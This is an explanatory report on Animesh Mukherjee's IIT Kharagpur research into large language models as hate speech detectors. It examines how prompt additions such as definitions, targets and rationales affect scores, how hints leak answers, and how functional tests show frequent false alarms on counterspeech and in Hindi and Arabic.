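# Animesh Mukherjee's research on large language models as hate speech detectors

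## What did Mukherjee's group set out to test?

Animesh Mukherjee is a professor of computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur. His group has studied for years how online hate speech spreads, how software can detect it and how people can answer it. Hate speech here means abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to it. In 2023 the group began testing whether general-purpose large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, could recognise hate speech when a researcher simply described the task and pasted in a post.

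On his university page, Mukherjee calls his field "content governance". He divides it into moderation (finding and reducing harmful content), dissemination (fairness on shopping platforms and in face and speech recognition) and maintenance (such as the quality of Wikipedia articles). Hate speech falls under moderation, and most of that work comes from Hate alert, a team in IIT Kharagpur's CNeRG lab that Mukherjee leads with Pawan Goyal. India Science and Technology, a government portal, lists him as head of a project on detecting and countering online hate that runs from 2024 to 2027.

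Mukherjee's group tested large language models as hate speech detectors mainly in two studies. *Probing LLMs for hate speech detection* (2023), by Sarthak Roy, Ashish Harshavardhan, Mukherjee and Punyajoy Saha, varied the contents of the prompt and measured how the score changed. Saha, then Mukherjee's doctoral student, had worked on hate speech detection in the lab since 2018. *Evaluating ChatGPT against Functionality Tests for Hate Speech Detection* (2024), by Mithun Das, Saurabh Kumar Pandey and Mukherjee, tested ChatGPT on short posts written for the purpose in 11 languages. Both studies rely heavily on datasets and test methods that predate ChatGPT.

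### Training a detector on labelled posts

The first hate speech detectors were word lists. *“HOT” ChatGPT* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) explains that such lists miss new insults and ignore context. Researchers then trained classifiers on posts that people had labelled. They turned each post into numbers, at first by counting its words and later by using language models such as BERT.

BERT is small by today's standards; the version Mukherjee's group used has 110 million parameters. It has already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. Researchers add one small layer on top, feed in labelled posts, and adjust the model until its output matches the human labels as often as possible. They hold some posts back and report the model's score on those.

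All of this depends on people reading the posts. For HateXplain, the group's main English dataset, 621 crowd workers took a trial round and 253 went on to the main task. Three people labelled each of 20,148 posts, about 60,000 judgements in all, not counting explanations. In a 2020 study cited by Li and colleagues, rating "uncivil" comments also harmed annotators psychologically and made them less accurate on later tasks. Roy and colleagues give both the labour and the distress as reasons for turning to language models.

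### HateXplain

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, a paper they presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, wanted a detector whose decisions people could check. They collected posts from Twitter and from Gab, a lightly moderated social network, using lists of abusive terms to find candidates. Annotators then supplied three things for each post:

- a label: hate speech, offensive or normal;
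- the target group, meaning the community that the post attacks, such as women, Muslims or refugees;
- for hateful and offensive posts, the rationale, meaning the words that had led them to their label.

Mathew and colleagues kept the middle label, "offensive", because plenty of crude language, in rap lyrics for example, attacks no protected group, and a detector that flags all of it would be useless. But the line between offensive and hateful is hard to draw. Agreement between annotators was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers dropped 919 posts that received a different label from each of the three annotators, which left 5,935 hateful posts, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal. About 88% of the hateful posts came from Gab, so a classifier could probably detect some of them just by learning what a Gab post looks like.

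The rationales average about five and a half words, in posts that average 23. Mathew and colleagues used them in training as well as in testing. BERT assigns each word an attention weight, roughly how much the word counts towards the result, and they penalised the model when its weights differed from the words people had highlighted. Accuracy barely moved, from 0.690 to 0.698, but the model got better at separating abusive posts from harmless ones that mention the same community. Detectors often fail at this because many learn to treat the word "Muslim" or "gay" as a sign of abuse in itself. Still, the models that classified best were not the ones whose highlighted words most closely matched those people chose.

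Researchers still use the HateXplain dataset, and *Bi-Attention HateXplain*, from January 2026, trains and tests on it, but its labels deserve some suspicion. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two specialists reviewed 597 test posts on which a new model had disagreed with the official label. They judged 335 of the labels problematic, about 17% of the whole test set, so a model with a perfect score would be reproducing many doubtful labels. The specialists looked only at disputed posts, so there may be more bad labels among the rest. However, a reviewer who knows a label is in dispute may be quicker to fault it.

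### Functional tests, and why accuracy misleads

A single score also doesn't show which posts a detector gets wrong. *HateCheckHIn* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem for Hindi and was the group's first use of functional tests. A functional test is a set of short, purpose-written cases that checks one ability. For example, a detector should label "I hate Hindus" as hateful but not "I hate apples". Functional testing comes from software engineering, and an English suite called HateCheck had already applied it to hate speech.

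Das and colleagues adapted 28 tests from HateCheck and wrote six more to cover how people in India type, with Hindi in Roman letters, English in Devanagari script, or both languages in one sentence. They filled templates with the names of ten target groups, including Dalits, women and Pakistanis, to produce 5,884 cases. One BERT-type model, trained on a standard Hindi dataset, caught none of the 310 hateful sentences in Romanised Hindi. It also labelled most counterspeech hateful, clearing only 15% of the posts that quoted hate in order to condemn it.

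The best of the three systems in that study, Google's Perspective, classified 64% of all cases correctly. But 4,468 of the 5,884 cases are hateful, so a program that labeled every case "hateful" would have scored 76%. A detector can therefore raise its accuracy, the share of correct answers, by choosing the larger class more often.

A made-up test shows the usual remedy. Suppose 90 of 100 posts are hateful and a detector flags nearly everything:

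| | Flagged as hateful | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 90 hateful posts | 89 | 1 |
| 10 harmless posts | 9 | 1 |

It gets 90 posts right, so its accuracy is 90%. Now take each label separately. *Precision* is the share of the detector's uses of a label that are correct; *recall* is the share of the posts truly in that class that it finds. For "hateful", precision is 89/98, or 0.91, and recall is 89/90, or 0.99. For "harmless", precision is 1/2 and recall only 1/10. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

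F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That gives 0.95 for "hateful" and 0.17 for "harmless". *Macro F1* is the plain average over the labels, here 0.56. The ten harmless posts count as much as the ninety hateful ones, so the detector no longer looks good.

On HateXplain's test posts, a program that always answered "normal" would be right 41% of the time and have a macro F1 of 0.19. BERT trained with rationales reached 0.687. (The 2023 study lists this baseline's F1 as 0.698, but in the original paper that figure is the accuracy.)

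### Asking a chatbot instead

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, seemed to reduce the need for human annotators. In zero-shot prompting, a researcher gives the model instructions and a post without first training it on labelled examples for the task. The researcher can change the definition of hate speech by rewriting a sentence in the prompt, whereas a trained classifier might need thousands of new labels. People still have to label posts for testing, but far fewer than they would for training.

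The first results looked good, partly because of the test's design. In *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2023) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT 795 tweets and asked whether each was implicitly hateful. It answered yes for 80%. But all 795 tweets were labeled "implicitly hateful", so the 80% measures only recall. The test could not measure false positives, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

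Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Reproduce Human-Generated Labels?*, had ChatGPT relabel 2,289 tweets about Asians and COVID-19 as hate, counterspeech or neutral. The problem was false positives. ChatGPT called 52% of the tweets hateful, while human annotators had called 19% hateful. It found almost all the hateful tweets (recall 0.969), but roughly two in three of the tweets it called hateful were not hateful by the human labels (precision 0.353).

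Li and colleagues, who posted their first version in April 2023, compared ChatGPT with crowd workers on hateful, offensive and toxic comments. Their published version reports about 80% agreement, with ChatGPT more consistent on harmless comments than on harmful ones. They also found that the wording of the prompt changed the results. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2023) covered many social science tasks and concluded that the models could not yet fully replace human analysis.

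Roy and colleagues argued that nobody had studied how extra context affects the model, and that a yes/no question like Huang's discarded the distinctions the original annotators had drawn. Their claim to be first is somewhat overstated, since both Huang's and Zhu's prompts had asked ChatGPT to explain its answer. But neither team had given the model the target group or a human annotator's reasons, and neither had added and removed such information one piece at a time to see which pieces helped.

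### From annotations to prompts

HateXplain suited that experiment well because, besides the label, it records which group a post attacks and which words justify the label (the rationale). A researcher can include the target group or the rationale in the prompt, or ask the model to give it along with the label. Including it tests whether the model can use a hint, while asking for it tests whether having to work out the target or the reason leads to a better label. Roy and colleagues also tried adding written definitions of the labels, and they compared each variation with a vanilla prompt that held only the post, the allowed labels and the answer format.

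They ran these prompts on three datasets:

| | HateXplain | Implicit hate | ToxicSpans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Twitter and Gab | Tweets from US hate groups and their followers | Civil Comments, a public set of online comments |
| Labels (posts tested) | hate speech (594), offensive (548), normal (782) | explicit hate (108), implicit hate (710), not hate (1,329) | toxic (1,000), non-toxic (1,000) |
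| Human reasons | highlighted words | a written statement of what the post implies | highlighted words |
| Target group | yes | for implicit hate only | no |

ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues introduced the implicit hate dataset in *Latent Hatred* (2021). Implicit hate is expressed in coded or indirect language, without an open slur or threat. To find it, they gathered 2015–2017 tweets from the most-followed accounts in eight ideological clusters of US hate groups, then filtered out posts with openly abusive words. Only about 3% of the remaining hateful tweets contain an expletive, compared with 70% in one widely used older dataset, so a word list would catch few of them.

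People struggle with these tweets too. The three crowd workers on each tweet all agreed less than half the time. In one tweet, the writer asks whether "identitarianism" has more of a future than the alt-right label. The human annotator explained its meaning as "non-white people are enemies". When Huang and colleagues gave ChatGPT that tweet three times, it answered "unclear", "yes" and "no".

ToxicSpans covers a broader category than hate speech. In *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) define toxic posts as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable ones that would make people want to leave a conversation. Calling other commenters idiots qualifies, though it attacks no protected group. The two categories overlap so little that when they searched ToxicSpans for the words highlighted in HateXplain, they did only slightly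 better than random guessing.

For about 5,000 of the 11,000 toxic posts in ToxicSpans, annotators could not agree on any specific words that made the post toxic, often because the insult lay in the meaning of the whole sentence. Roy and colleagues needed highlighted words for their prompts, so they drew their 1,000 toxic posts only from the remaining posts. That probably made this the easiest of the three tests, since the posts they left out include the sarcastic and indirect ones.

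## Does extra information in the prompt help a model recognise hate speech?

Extra information sometimes helps. Roy and colleagues tried ten versions of the prompt and report in their abstract that including the target group improved performance by about 20–30% on average, but the average calculated from their own scores is nearer 10%. The group names also came from human annotators, and in one dataset they revealed the answer.

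The team tested three models. GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) is a March 2023 version of the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, and Davinci (text-davinci-003) is a slightly older OpenAI model. Flan-T5 (flan-t5-large) is a much smaller open model from Google. All three are long obsolete, so their scores only show how models performed in 2023.

### Ten versions of one prompt

Take an invented, harmless post: "My Muslim neighbours brought us dinner when the power went out." The vanilla prompt for HateXplain tells the model to classify the post as normal, offensive or hate speech and to answer with the label only. It also shows what each permitted answer looks like. The right answer here is "normal". Five other versions each add one thing:

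| Version | What changes | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | A sentence defining each label | Label |
| Explanation supplied | The human annotators' reason for their label | Label |
| Target supplied | The group that annotators named as the victim | Label |
| Explanation requested | An instruction to pick out the hateful or offensive words | Label and words |
| Target requested | An instruction to name the group the post attacks | Label and group |

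The last four versions combine the definitions with each of the other additions in turn. No version includes both a target and an explanation.

On the implicit hate dataset, where explanations are full statements, Roy and colleagues asked the model for a 15-word explanation. ToxicSpans has no target annotations, so they could ask the model to name the target but could not supply it in the prompt.

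### The scores

These are the macro F1 scores for the vanilla prompt and the five single additions, on test sets of 1,924 posts (HateXplain), 2,147 (implicit hate) and 2,000 (ToxicSpans):

| Dataset | Model | Vanilla | Definitions | Explanation supplied | Explanation requested | Target supplied | Target requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
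| | Davinci | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| | Flan-T5 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Implicit hate | GPT-3.5 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.61* | 0.35 |
| | Davinci | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.68* | 0.47 |
| | Flan-T5 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.57* | 0.63 |
| ToxicSpans | GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.68 | – | 0.69 |
| | Davinci | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | – | 0.64 |
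| | Flan-T5 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 | – | 0.56 |

*These three scores leave out the explicitly hateful posts, so they are not comparable with the vanilla column.

With the vanilla prompt, the smallest model, Flan-T5, did best on two of the three datasets. Its training may partly explain this, since Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) point out in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* that the training data included hate speech and toxicity datasets.

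On HateXplain, no prompt matched the older approach of training BERT with rationales, which had a macro F1 of 0.687. The best prompt, which gave Flan-T5 both the definitions and the human-supplied target, reached 0.62. BERT had a large advantage because it had trained on about 15,000 posts labelled by the same pool of annotators and could learn where they drew the line between offensive and hateful.

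That advantage disappeared on other data. When Roy and colleagues ran the same BERT model on ToxicSpans without retraining it, it found only 20% of the toxic comments. Its reported F1 of 0.31 seems to cover only the toxic label. If so, its macro F1 would be about 0.50, still far below the 0.68 or more that all three language models reached with the vanilla prompt.

### Definitions, explanations and combinations

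Adding definitions to the prompt raised the score in six of the nine model–dataset pairs and lowered it in three. All three models improved on implicit hate, where the label names alone explain little. On HateXplain, GPT-3.5 gained ten points, but Davinci lost eight and Flan-T5 lost twelve. That dataset's definition of "offensive" covers abusive slurs and derogatory terms that "may not be hate speech", which doesn't resolve the hard cases. GPT-3.5 often labelled offensive posts as hate speech without the definitions, but often labelled hate speech as offensive with them.

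Explanations also had mixed effects. The abstract reports an improvement of about 10–20%, but the average change across the nine pairs is about 5% when the researchers supplied the explanation and 3% when they asked the model for one. The 3% is slightly too high because it includes a macro F1 of 0.82 for Flan-T5 on ToxicSpans, which cannot be correct. Macro F1 is never higher than the midpoint between average precision and average recall. Those were 0.84 and 0.78 for that prompt, so the score could be at most 0.81.

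The models' explanations also differed from the human ones. On HateXplain, the overlap between the offending words a model listed and the words the annotators highlighted was 0.15 for GPT-3.5 and 0.05 for Davinci, on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores are very low, even allowing that a model can pick reasonable words that the annotators did not.

Combining additions to the prompt rarely helped. Of the 33 combinations the team scored, only five did better than either addition alone, and three of those were Flan-T5 on HateXplain. Davinci's HateXplain score fell from 0.45 with the vanilla prompt to 0.33 when the prompt included definitions and requested the target. Roy and colleagues don't explain why, but a longer prompt with two tasks may have been harder for these models to follow.

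### Where the 20–30% comes from

The percentages are relative gains. GPT-3.5 went from 0.39 to 0.52 on HateXplain when the prompt included the target, which is 13 points of F1 but a 33% improvement on a low starting score. In the text of the paper, Roy and colleagues report these changes for supplied targets:

| | GPT-3.5 | Davinci | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | +33.33% | +26.67% | −6.78% |
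| Implicit hate | +17.30% | about 0 | −9.52% |

The mean of the six is about 10%, or four points of F1. Without Flan-T5 it is 19%, close to the bottom of the claimed range. That range may date from before the team added Flan-T5. The abstract that Roy and colleagues published in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, still lists only GPT-3.5 and text-davinci.

Flan-T5's true drop was probably larger than 9.52%. The implicit hate dataset has no targets for explicitly hateful posts, so the researchers excluded those posts from this experiment. For a fair comparison, they recalculated the vanilla scores without them, and GPT-3.5's rose from 0.32 to 0.52 and Davinci's from 0.36 to 0.68. But they kept Flan-T5's old vanilla score of 0.63, and its drop would be larger if that score had also risen.

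The significance tests are largely inconclusive. For each model and dataset, Roy and colleagues compared the vanilla prompt with the best-performing one and concluded that the results were significant. But they report a p-value of 0.9946 for Davinci on HateXplain, far above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

That may be a misprint, because Davinci's accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.57 over 1,924 posts, far more than chance is likely to produce. Or the test may have compared something other than correct answers. On ToxicSpans, Davinci's accuracy rose only from 0.71 to 0.72, and the reported p-value for that rise is 0.015.

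### Hints that give away the answer

A bigger problem is that a researcher can supply the target as a hint only if a person has already read the post and decided whom it attacks, which is most of the work of labelling it.

In the implicit hate dataset, the hint revealed whether a post was hateful. Annotators had named targets only for the implicitly hateful posts, so Roy and colleagues filled in "none" for the harmless ones. With the explicitly hateful posts removed, 710 hateful posts came with the name of a group and 1,329 harmless posts came with "none", so a program could have achieved a perfect score of 1.00 using only the hint.

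Oddly, the models made little use of information about the target. GPT-3.5 improved to 0.61, Davinci gained nothing and Flan-T5 seems to have got worse. The prompt's wording may be the reason. It only asked for a classification "with respect to the victim community" and then gave the annotated value, without explaining what "none" meant. So neither GPT-3.5's gain nor Davinci's lack of one is good evidence about whether knowing the target helps a model understand a post.

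For HateXplain, Roy and colleagues don't state which target they supplied for normal posts. Mathew and colleagues had given annotators "None" as an option, but their bias tests also use normal posts that mention a particular community. The post about the neighbours might therefore have come with "Islam" or "none". The more normal posts came with "none", the more easily a model could infer the right label from the target. The two largest gains from supplied targets, 33% and 27%, are hard to interpret without this detail.

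The supplied explanations have the same flaw. Normal posts in HateXplain have no highlighted words, so the researchers used the entire post as its own rationale. They did the same for non-toxic comments in ToxicSpans. In HateXplain, a hateful or offensive post came with about five highlighted words, while the harmless post about dinner would have come with all eleven of its words. A model could therefore do well by checking whether the explanation was a copy of the post, which makes Flan-T5's 0.83 on ToxicSpans with these explanations hard to interpret. Its 0.80 with definitions alone doesn't have that problem, because every post came with the same definitions.

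### Letting the model name the target

A working moderation system has only the post and perhaps some context, so asking the model to identify the target itself is a more realistic test. On HateXplain, GPT-3.5 got almost the whole benefit this way, scoring 0.50 compared with 0.52 when it was given the human-annotated target. Davinci's score rose from 0.45 to 0.57 with the annotated target but fell to 0.38 when it had to name the target itself.

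Davinci's score on implicit hate rose from 0.36 to 0.47 when it was asked to name the target, and that prompt contained no hint that could have leaked the answer. Across the three models and those two datasets, asking for the target raised F1 by about two points on average, half as much as supplying it.

On ToxicSpans, asking the model to name the targeted group lowered Davinci's score by seven points and Flan-T5's by thirteen. Many toxic comments insult an individual rather than a group, and a model that finds no targeted group may label the comment harmless. Flan-T5's errors fit this explanation, since it mostly missed toxic comments with this prompt but mostly mislabelled harmless ones as toxic with every other prompt.

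Roy and colleagues added target information to the prompt when testing already trained models. They did not train any detectors, so their experiment cannot show what they conclude, that future datasets for training hate speech detectors should "almost always benefit" from target annotations. A detector trained on such annotations would have to classify new posts without them.

Annotating targets is useful for other reasons, such as checking whether a detector fails one community more than another. Some evidence also suggests that human annotations help during training, though it concerns rationales rather than targets. In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for Hindi, Telugu and English and found that using human rationales in training improved both classifications and explanations.

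### What later studies found

Work on newer models has mostly confirmed that definitions have uneven effects. Melis and colleagues collected 20 definitions of hate speech, mostly from research papers and platform policies, and broke them into 14 elements, such as the target, a list of protected characteristics and a note that hate can be implicit. They recombined the elements into consistently worded definitions and used them to test Llama-3, Mistral and a larger Flan-T5 on three datasets, with 3,901 posts from each.

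In six of the nine model–dataset pairs, a prompt with the best of 18 definitions scored one to six points higher than a prompt with none. In the other three pairs, every definition lowered the score. Llama-3 did best on one test suite without a definition, and Melis and colleagues suspect that the suite was in its training data. Choosing the best definition after seeing the scores overstates the benefit of definitions, since a moderator would have to choose one beforehand.

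Their more useful finding is that a single sentence in the definition can correct a known weakness, but may create another. When they told Mistral that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions don't count as hate speech, its error rate on harmless posts that look hateful fell from 35% to 23%, though it missed more of the real hate. Mentioning implicit hate reduced its errors on the subtler hateful cases. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) also reports that the answers of three open models changed with the complexity of the definition.

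The labels used for scoring may partly explain the uneven results. If annotators didn't consistently apply the written definition, a model that follows it closely will have some correct answers marked wrong. In *DefVerify*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2025) found gaps between the stated definitions of six popular datasets and the behaviour of models on them.

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *The Alignment of Large Language Models’ Responses to Subjective Variations*, Bunovska (2026) avoided the problem by relabelling 3,634 test cases for each of six definitions. Bulgarian law, for example, doesn't list gender among its protected characteristics, so an attack on women may count as hate speech under other definitions but not under that one. Legal and platform definitions generally guided the two small models better than definitions built from an academic framework. This design tests whether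 a model applies the rule it is given, which matters more to a platform with its own policy than agreement with HateXplain's crowd workers.

Newer models don't necessarily do well without such help. In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models a bare true-or-false question about nearly all of HateXplain. The best model's chance-corrected agreement with the human majority was 0.34, and the other two models' was almost exactly 0. Individual annotators agreed with their colleagues at about 0.47. Piot and colleagues never varied the prompt, so their results don't show whether a definition would have closed the gap.

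In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) tested another kind of context on 521 messages from a white supremacist forum. They labelled each claim in a message as a factual claim worth checking, an unimportant factual claim or an opinion, and included the labels in the prompt. The three largest of their 12 models gained 0.12 to 0.15 in macro F1 on average, depending on whether the labels came from people alone or from people and a model. The scores of small and medium models fell on average.

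These marks also came from annotation, but they were a much weaker clue to whether a message was hateful than Roy's targets were. About half of the claims in hateful messages were worth checking, compared with about a third in harmless ones.

However, the large models averaged only 0.52 without the marks, while the medium models averaged 0.71. Even with the marks, the large models stayed below 0.71, and the best score in the experiment, 0.785, came from a medium model without them. Roy's HateXplain results look similar. GPT-3.5 had the lowest score with the vanilla prompt and improved with all five additions, while Flan-T5 had the highest and improved with only one, by a single point. Extra information may mainly help models that do badly with the vanilla prompt. If so, the gains from 2023 are weak evidence of how much it would help today's strongest models, which none of these studies tested.

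## Which posts, languages and target groups do the models get wrong?

In 2023, ChatGPT rarely missed hate in purpose-written tests, but it often labelled harmless posts as hateful. It made this mistake most often with counterspeech, and far more often in Hindi and Arabic than in English. Newer models also struggle with counterspeech, and their accuracy still varies by language and target group.

Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023) ran three sets of functional tests on ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, the preprint of their 2024 paper. HateCheck covers English, and Multilingual HateCheck adds 36,582 cases in ten other languages. HatemojiCheck has 3,930 English cases for emoji-based hate. They put every case into the same prompt, which defined hate speech and asked for a yes or no.

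All the cases in one functional test share the same correct answer, and many tests have a counterpart with similar words and the opposite answer. For example, "I hate women" is hateful, but "Anyone who says 'I hate women' should be ashamed" is not. A detector that reacts only to the words "hate" and "women" will get the first right and the second wrong. Comparing a detector's scores on the two tests therefore shows whether it can tell hate from a quotation of hate.

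### Why Hindi scored 67.3

The model's overall score was 89.2 in English, 71.6 in Arabic and 67.3 in Hindi, the lowest of the 11 languages. Das and colleagues call these scores macro F1, but they match the average of the model's recall on hateful and harmless cases. In Hindi, the model correctly classified 96.3% of the 2,488 hateful cases but only 38.3% (412) of the 1,077 harmless ones, which gives an average of 67.3.

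A program that answered "yes" to everything would score 50 on this measure, with all the hateful cases right and all the harmless ones wrong. ChatGPT in Hindi was closer to that program than to a perfect detector. It called about 58% of the harmless cases hateful and gave no clear answer on nearly 4%. (A true macro F1, worked out from the same counts, would be about 70, so the mislabelled measure changes little here.)

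The model also gave no label for 3.5% of the Arabic cases. Some of these responses gave the reason that it was "an English language model", although it had classified almost all the other Arabic cases. Das and colleagues call this caution admirable, but the reason appears too inconsistently to be much help to a moderator deciding which answers to trust.

### Counterspeech, insults and emojis

These are the percentages of harmless cases that ChatGPT classified correctly in four of the languages:

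| Harmless cases | English | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes hate to condemn it | 41.0 | 31.1 | 1.4 | 8.2 |
| Condemns hate without quoting it | 59.6 | 46.3 | 13.0 | 4.1 |
| Negates a hateful statement | 91.0 | 84.3 | 40.7 | 33.6 |
| Neutral statement naming a protected group | 95.2 | 75.0 | 87.9 | 50.7 |
| Positive statement naming a protected group | 100 | 97.1 | 78.1 | 60.5 |
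| Swearing without hate | 98.0 | 97.0 | 62.0 | 53.0 |
| Abuse of an individual | 58.5 | 44.6 | 37.5 | 32.3 |
| Abuse of an unprotected group | 75.8 | 44.6 | 49.2 | 35.4 |

The model scored below 50% on counterspeech that quotes hate in every language. In English, 159 of its 249 errors on harmless cases were on the two kinds of counterspeech. A platform that used the model to remove posts would therefore punish many of the people who answer hate, which Das and colleagues call "unacceptable".

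In Hindi, the model got only half of the harmless cases right even when counterspeech was excluded, and it did badly on plain statements that merely named a protected group.

The prompt's definition covered only protected groups, so the correct answer for insults aimed at a profession was "no". The model gave that answer in 75.8% of the English cases but in only 35% to 55% of the cases in the other ten languages. Each of these tests has about 65 cases per language, so one answer moves the score by about 1.5 points. The gap between English and the other languages is large enough to take seriously, but differences like the one between French and German are too small.

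The model scored high on most kinds of hateful post, and most of the exceptions involved emojis. It caught 98.9% of sentences such as "I find all [group] disgusting", but only 63.9% when a positive emoji, such as a pair of raised hands, followed the insult. It also missed about a quarter of the hateful posts in which emojis replaced both the group's name and another key word. When emojis replaced letters in a slur, it wrongly flagged nearly half of the counterspeech sentences of the form "I hate people who say [slur]".

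### Differences between target groups

In English, the model scored 83.9 on cases about Black people and 91.4 on cases about women. The differences were larger in Hindi, where it scored 53.4 for Black people, 56.0 for lower-caste people, 60.7 for trans people and 71.2 for women. The Hindi suite includes lower-caste people and people from north-east India because the targets were chosen to be relevant to each language.

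The low scores here are much more likely to come from flagging harmless posts about a group than from missing hate against it. If the model caught hate against each group about as often as it did in Hindi overall, it correctly cleared only about one in ten of the harmless cases about Black people and one in six of those about lower-caste people. Posts that defended or mentioned lower-caste people would then be at greater risk of removal than similar posts about women.

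### From test cases to real posts

A low score on a functional test is good evidence of a specific weakness, because the cases are short and the right answer is clear. A high score is weaker evidence of skill, partly because many cases fill the same template with different group names, so 140 cases may contain far fewer than 140 different sentences. HateCheck was also public before ChatGPT's release, so some of it may have been in the model's training data.

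The error rates don't apply to a real platform either. About 70% of the Hindi cases are hateful, a far larger share than in ordinary conversation, and the authors wrote many of the harmless cases to resemble hate. A model that wrongly flags 58% of those would probably flag a much smaller share of everyday posts about food or cricket. But harmless posts outnumber hateful ones by so much on a real platform that even a small error rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections.

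The test cases also lack the context of real posts, which have a speaker, a conversation and sometimes a shared joke. Das and colleagues did not test posts that mix languages, emojis in non-English posts, or code words for a target group.

### Nine kinds of error in real posts

Roy and colleagues looked for error patterns in real posts, using the three datasets from their prompt experiment. GPT-3.5's most frequent mistake in all three was to label harmless posts as harmful, which agrees with the functional tests. Flan-T5, however, labelled many hateful and offensive posts in HateXplain as normal.

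They then built an error typology, a sorted list of the kinds of post that the models got wrong:

1. They took each model's answers to the prompt that included definitions and requested an explanation.
2. They ranked the posts by how closely the model's explanation matched the human one, with the worst matches first. For HateXplain and ToxicSpans, they selected 80 low-scoring posts each.
3. They looked for posts that all three models had misjudged, either by calling a harmless post harmful or by missing a harmful one.
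4. They ran a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) on those posts. LDA finds words that tend to occur in the same posts and sorts them into a number of topics that the researcher sets in advance, here three per dataset.
5. Two hate speech researchers named each topic from its four most probable words, and three experts checked the names and agreed on them.

The result was five kinds of false alarm and four kinds of miss:

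| Kind of error | Dataset | A post that the models misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | |
| The word "racist" | Implicit hate | A complaint about people who yell that they aren't racist |
| Pro-white sentiment | Implicit hate | A question about why appreciating one's heritage is "white privilege" |
| Sensitive words | Implicit hate | A comparison of Black and white unemployment rates |
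| Political opinion | ToxicSpans | A comment that calls the Liberals' use of the Trudeau name a failed experiment |
| Fact-checking of political news | ToxicSpans | A comment that a headline about Trump had changed at least twice |
| **Misses** | | |
| Negation | HateXplain | A play on the film disclaimer about animals, with a racial slur in place of the animals |
| Unknown slang | HateXplain | A three-word post that links Muslims to spying through a coined insult |
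| Double meanings | HateXplain | A photo caption with a word for lesbians that can also be a slur |
| Implied insult | ToxicSpans | A sarcastic comment about white Christians, with no openly abusive word for them |

The false alarms suggest that the models flagged posts for mentioning a sensitive subject, whatever the writer said about it. The misses are more informative, because the functional tests had found so few. On HateCheck, ChatGPT caught 99.3% of the English cases with slurs, but a fixed list of well-known slurs cannot test whether a model recognises a newly invented insult.

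The topic names are less reliable than the examples. LDA ignores word order, so it cannot detect negation. The word list for the "negation" topic begins with "toxic", "talk", "men" and "masculinity", so the researchers must have chosen the name by reading the posts. Negation may not have caused these errors, since ChatGPT caught every English HateCheck case that expressed hate by negating something positive.

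The second step also did less than it seems to for hateful posts that the model missed. A model that calls a hateful post "normal" has no offensive words to list, so its explanation will match the human one badly whatever its reasoning was.

Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels, especially where three models all disagree with the label. The specialists who reviewed disputed HateXplain labels in 2025 faulted more than half of them. The photo caption in the table, for example, has the human label "offensive", but many readers would probably agree with the models.

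Because the typology is based on so few posts, all in English, it is best read as a list of errors to test for. It doesn't estimate how common each error is, and it leaves out every mistake that only one or two of the models made.

### Which failures newer models still show

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) retested counterspeech fairly directly. It used functional tests to evaluate 12 models in eight languages spoken in Southeast Asia, including Thai, Tamil and Vietnamese. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, was best in every language, with F1 scores between 80 and 89. But across the models, scores were lowest on the two counterspeech tests. Further training on hate speech from social media helped the nine open models, though many still did worse than chance on counterspeech.

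Ng and colleagues also found that models often misclassified negated hateful statements as hate. They had less trouble with abuse of objects, individuals and unprotected groups, so that weakness from 2023 may have eased. But Mandarin is the only language in both this study and Das's, so the two don't make a clean before-and-after comparison.

Some newer models also mistake harmless swearing for hate speech, an error ChatGPT mostly avoided in English. In *Profanity as a cue* (March 2026), Ye, Song and colleagues found that small open models often made this mistake on English HateCheck. When the researchers added a swear word to the end of harmless sentences, accuracy fell sharply, and it fell further for the larger models. Llama Guard 3, a model built for moderation, was less affected.

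Not every model labels too many harmless posts as hate. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on 36 English datasets and tested it on Multilingual HateCheck. It did worst in Arabic and Hindi, as ChatGPT had in 2023, but because it missed hate rather than because it flagged harmless posts. It was nearly perfect on harmless cases in every language. Together, the two results suggest that weak coverage of a language lowers a model's score, while the model's training affects which of these errors it makes.

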